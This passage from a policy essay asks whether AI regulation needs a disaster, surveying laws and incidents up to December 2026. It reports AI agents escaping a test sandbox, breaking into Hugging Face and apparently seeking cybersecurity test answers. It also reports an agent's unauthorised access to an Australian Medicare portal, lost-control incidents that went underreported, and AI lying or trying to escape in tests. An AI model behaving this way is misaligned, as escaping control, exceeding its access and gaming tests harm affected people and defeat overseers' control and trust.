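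Organised advocates and a drafted proposal are the conditions that people can most influence in advance. The drug reformers had both in 1937. AI regulation has many advocates and proposals, including Russell's, but they compete. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States attract great attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. They also warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned from the event, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

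### Objections to relying on a disaster

The most serious objection is that the disaster might be irreversible. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a much weaker system. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a dangerous system could still give people a warning by trying and failing. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities. It might also act too early if it expected its developers to change its goals before it was strong enough to win. Both arguments are speculative.

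If the disaster comes from a weaker system, governments may act only against misuse by terrorists, and developers could argue that the world now needs better AI to defend itself. The LessWrong post predicts a similar response after a cyberattack, and says that if a hostile country were responsible, the public would be angry at that country.

A frightened government might also choose secrecy or military control instead of safety rules. The 1946 nuclear law, for example, put weapons production first and restricted information so tightly that private industry could not develop reactors. Research by Birkland and a co-author, summarised on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page, found that the focus on homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention away from natural hazards and weakened the government's ability to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina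 revealed in 2005. If AI laboratories became part of a national security programme, outsiders would find it harder to check whether their systems were safe.

People may also get used to small incidents. If Anyone Builds It describes the response to AI systems that lied or tried to escape in tests as "a collective shrug". But familiarity may not always numb people. According to research on focusing events by DeLeo and colleagues, windows for new policy tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, not after a single event. Several medium-sized AI incidents might therefore do more to bring about regulation than one large one, if people saw them as the same problem.

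Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster would not by itself slow the race. In Tan's model, two players compete to launch AGI. Launching costs I, and whoever launches first takes a prize worth V. The system works safely with probability π, and otherwise each player suffers damage D. The player that launches can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The player that waits can expect −(1 − π)D, since its rival's launch exposes it to the same danger. Launching is therefore better by πV − I, which does not depend on D. If V is 100, I is 10 and π is 0.8, the advantage is 70 whether D is 100 or 1,000.

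A disaster that leads both players to think D is larger therefore changes nothing. If each believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the disaster makes matters worse, because each becomes more anxious to launch first.

The result assumes that the rival will launch if the first player waits. In an assurance game, where one player's restraint can bring about the other's, D matters again and a shared fright could help both stop. Tan also accepts that a disaster would work if it led regulators to change the payoffs, for instance by requiring a large deposit that developers forfeit if they launch an uncertified system. The executive also expects a disaster to work through governments, so Tan's model is more an argument against trusting frightened companies than against the executive's forecast.

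A disaster could still lead to regulation. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and the next year Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act. If Anyone Builds It concedes that politicians might use even a minor AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted to. As a precedent, it cites the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials had wanted to overthrow its government beforehand.

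The early nuclear age also shows how such an opportunity can be lost. Hatz describes a few years around the end of the Second World War when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The American version, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. China would have the same objection to any plan that stopped AI development while American companies were ahead, no matter how many people a disaster had just killed.

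## What governments did about AI from 2023 to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI incident had come close to the scale Russell described. Governments still passed binding AI laws, which disproves the broad claim that no regulation will come without a disaster. The executive's narrower claim about *effective* regulation has held up better, because no government yet requires developers to show, before release, that people can keep their most capable models under control.

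| Measure | Date | What prompted it | Binding? | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Arrival of ChatGPT-style chatbots | Yes | In practice, for public chatbots |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Rapid progress in AI | Yes, on reporting | No |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; applies in stages to August 2028 | A 2021 proposal, later widened to general-purpose models | Yes | Not for general-purpose models |
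| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Fear of future catastrophes | Never became law | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | The veto of SB 1047 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Fear of future catastrophes | Yes | No |
| US model-review order | June 2026 | Security worries about new models | Apparently not | No, but up to 30 days' early access |
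| US export controls on Anthropic | 12–30 June 2026 | Reported holes in safeguards | Yes | No; imposed after release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Fear of future catastrophes | Yes | No |
| Australia's planned standards | Announced November 2026 | Earlier plans, sped up by a data breach | Not yet | Not settled |

### Does China test AI before release?

Russell has long cited China as a country that regulates AI more strictly than the West. According to Fortune, in 2023 he contrasted its rules for generative AI with those of the United States and Britain, which he said had "no red lines whatsoever".

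Russell is right that China requires testing. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator treats registration as permission to launch. *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, calls these requirements for consumer products stronger than any in the United States.

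But the tests mostly cover content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and copyright infringement, and tells developers to compile at least 2,000 test questions. The list does not include helping someone make a pathogen or escaping the developer's control. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post, says that Chinese companies do not test for such dangerous capabilities before release, and that DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model without documented safety testing.

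Russell's statement is therefore accurate about the procedure but misleading about its purpose. China has something close to licensing for chatbots because the Communist Party already controlled what people could publish. The LessWrong post argues that the Chinese government could also use its existing powers to require tests for catastrophic risks. China would then come closer to Russell's standard than any Western country.

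### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the final text appeared in July 2024. No disaster prompted the Act. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Under *Article 52* of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets this threshold. *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does not have to wait for approval, but under *Article 93* officials can later ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover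 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU has adopted a version of Russell's demand that unsafe systems come off the market, with a smaller fine than the 10 per cent of revenue he proposed. It has not adopted his demand that developers prove a system is safe before releasing it. Developers must assess the risks, but they can release a model before the Commission has decided whether the assessment is adequate.

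The Act comes closer to licensing for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale. But the European Commission's *Article 43* lets developers assess most of the listed uses themselves. It requires an outside body mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need outside checks.

In mid-2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen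 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and that the changes were cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Someone who wants stricter regulation could also object to the delay. Legislators who act before a disaster may find it hard to keep to their own timetable.

The same amendments added one new prohibition, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It applies from December 2026 and followed a scandal at the start of that year, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images of real women. The scandal involved no deaths but helped change European law within months, though only for that harm.

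### American laws before the summer of 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but it did not let officials block a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

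California's legislature then passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves instead of needing a licence, but the bill was still closer to Russell's standard than anything American legislators have enacted since. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost whether or not people used them for anything risky. He nonetheless wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

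A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The disasters Russell has in mind would far exceed that threshold, but Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* points out that developers write their own safety standards and may change them. The magazine reports that OpenAI released a coding model early in 2026 although its safeguards appeared to fall short of the company's published framework. The campaign group PauseAI demanded an investigation.

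New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The legislature's original version would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditors check the company but do not decide whether each new model is safe enough to sell.

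No disaster prompted these state laws. Legislators proposed to restrict releases and ended up requiring disclosure, a pattern the executive would recognise.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Dispatches reports that by March 2026 Trump had accepted some federal rules on matters such as child safety but still wanted to pre-empt the states.

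### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a government review of the most advanced AI models. Dispatches describes a required 30-day security analysis before release. But Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes a voluntary scheme that can give officials up to 30 days of early access, and says the United States has no mandatory framework. Even a compulsory 30-day wait would not amount to licensing unless officials could then block the release.

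Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used much blunter powers. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access, inside or outside the United States, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released on 9 June. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer.

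Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration may have had other motives. In February it had declared Anthropic a threat to the military supply chain because the company would not let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

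Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, report that by 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models. They add that OpenAI had by then agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Scribner says Mythos came back after Anthropic added safeguards.

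This episode is the best evidence against the executive's view of governments as passive. Within three days of a release, the United States forced a leading developer to take its best models offline, although there were no known victims. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

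They were still a poor substitute for the regulation Russell wants. The order was based on users' nationality, although a model that escapes human control is just as dangerous when its users are American. It set no general standard that Anthropic or anyone else could meet in advance. It stopped one company for less than three weeks while its rivals kept selling, so it did little to slow the race.

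### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint California later filed. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. No one is known to have been hurt, but officials treated the break-in as a warning.

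California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The break-in evidently led to the case: *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the investigation began after the break-in, which the state now calls "entirely foreseeable". Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by building dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

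Both claims rely on general laws that long predate modern AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking remedies including court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, the penalties would total $1 billion if each defendant had 200,000 proven violations. Such a count is more plausible because California courts have sometimes treated each misled customer as a separate violation.

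The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. This suggests that outsiders who rely on a company's announcements will badly underestimate how often such incidents happen. It does not prove a breach of SB 53, because companies report incidents under that law to state officials, not the public.

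In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. A victory for California could impose strict conditions on OpenAI and frighten its competitors, but it would not require all developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

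Scribner lists several bills that were before Congress in September. One was the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose name and timing suggest that the break-in helped to inspire it. Another was a permanent ban on superintelligence, which legislators were already discussing before the break-in became public. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported a call in July for governments to set up a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability, so industry opposition cannot fully explain the delay. Scribner also mentions fear of losing ground to China and disagreement about how far regulation should go.

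### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The company did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of Parliament in October.

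On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would set up an AI regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies offering frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One is to consider creating a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

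The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) says the government was already toughening its approach and that the breach accelerated it. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) was already reporting that new laws might begin in 2027. But the review and its proposals on incident reporting are direct responses to the breach, and the government probably would not have moved as fast if a foreign company's software had not entered a health system without permission.

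These are promises so far, and Parliament still has to pass a law. The review recommends that officials *consider* reporting rules but creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The announcement also leaves open whether a model that fails its evaluation could still be sold, which is the most important question for Russell's standard. If such a model could not be sold, Australia will have introduced something like licensing after an incident that injured nobody, and the executive will have been wrong about at least one government. But no leading developer is based in Australia, so the country could keep a dangerous model out of its own market without preventing an American company from building it.

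### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Committees can use both without the president's agreement, so Congress will probably learn more about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in whether or not it passes a law.

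Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It reports that the industry's campaign groups did badly in the elections and those favouring safety rules did well, though AI was the deciding issue in few races. A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump wants to pre-empt state laws, which gives the two sides something to trade. A deal could replace the state laws with a stronger or weaker federal law.

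A popular AI law might not address the dangers Russell worries about. WilmerHale says that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In 2027, Congress could satisfy many voters with these concerns without requiring any developer to prove that a frontier model is safe.
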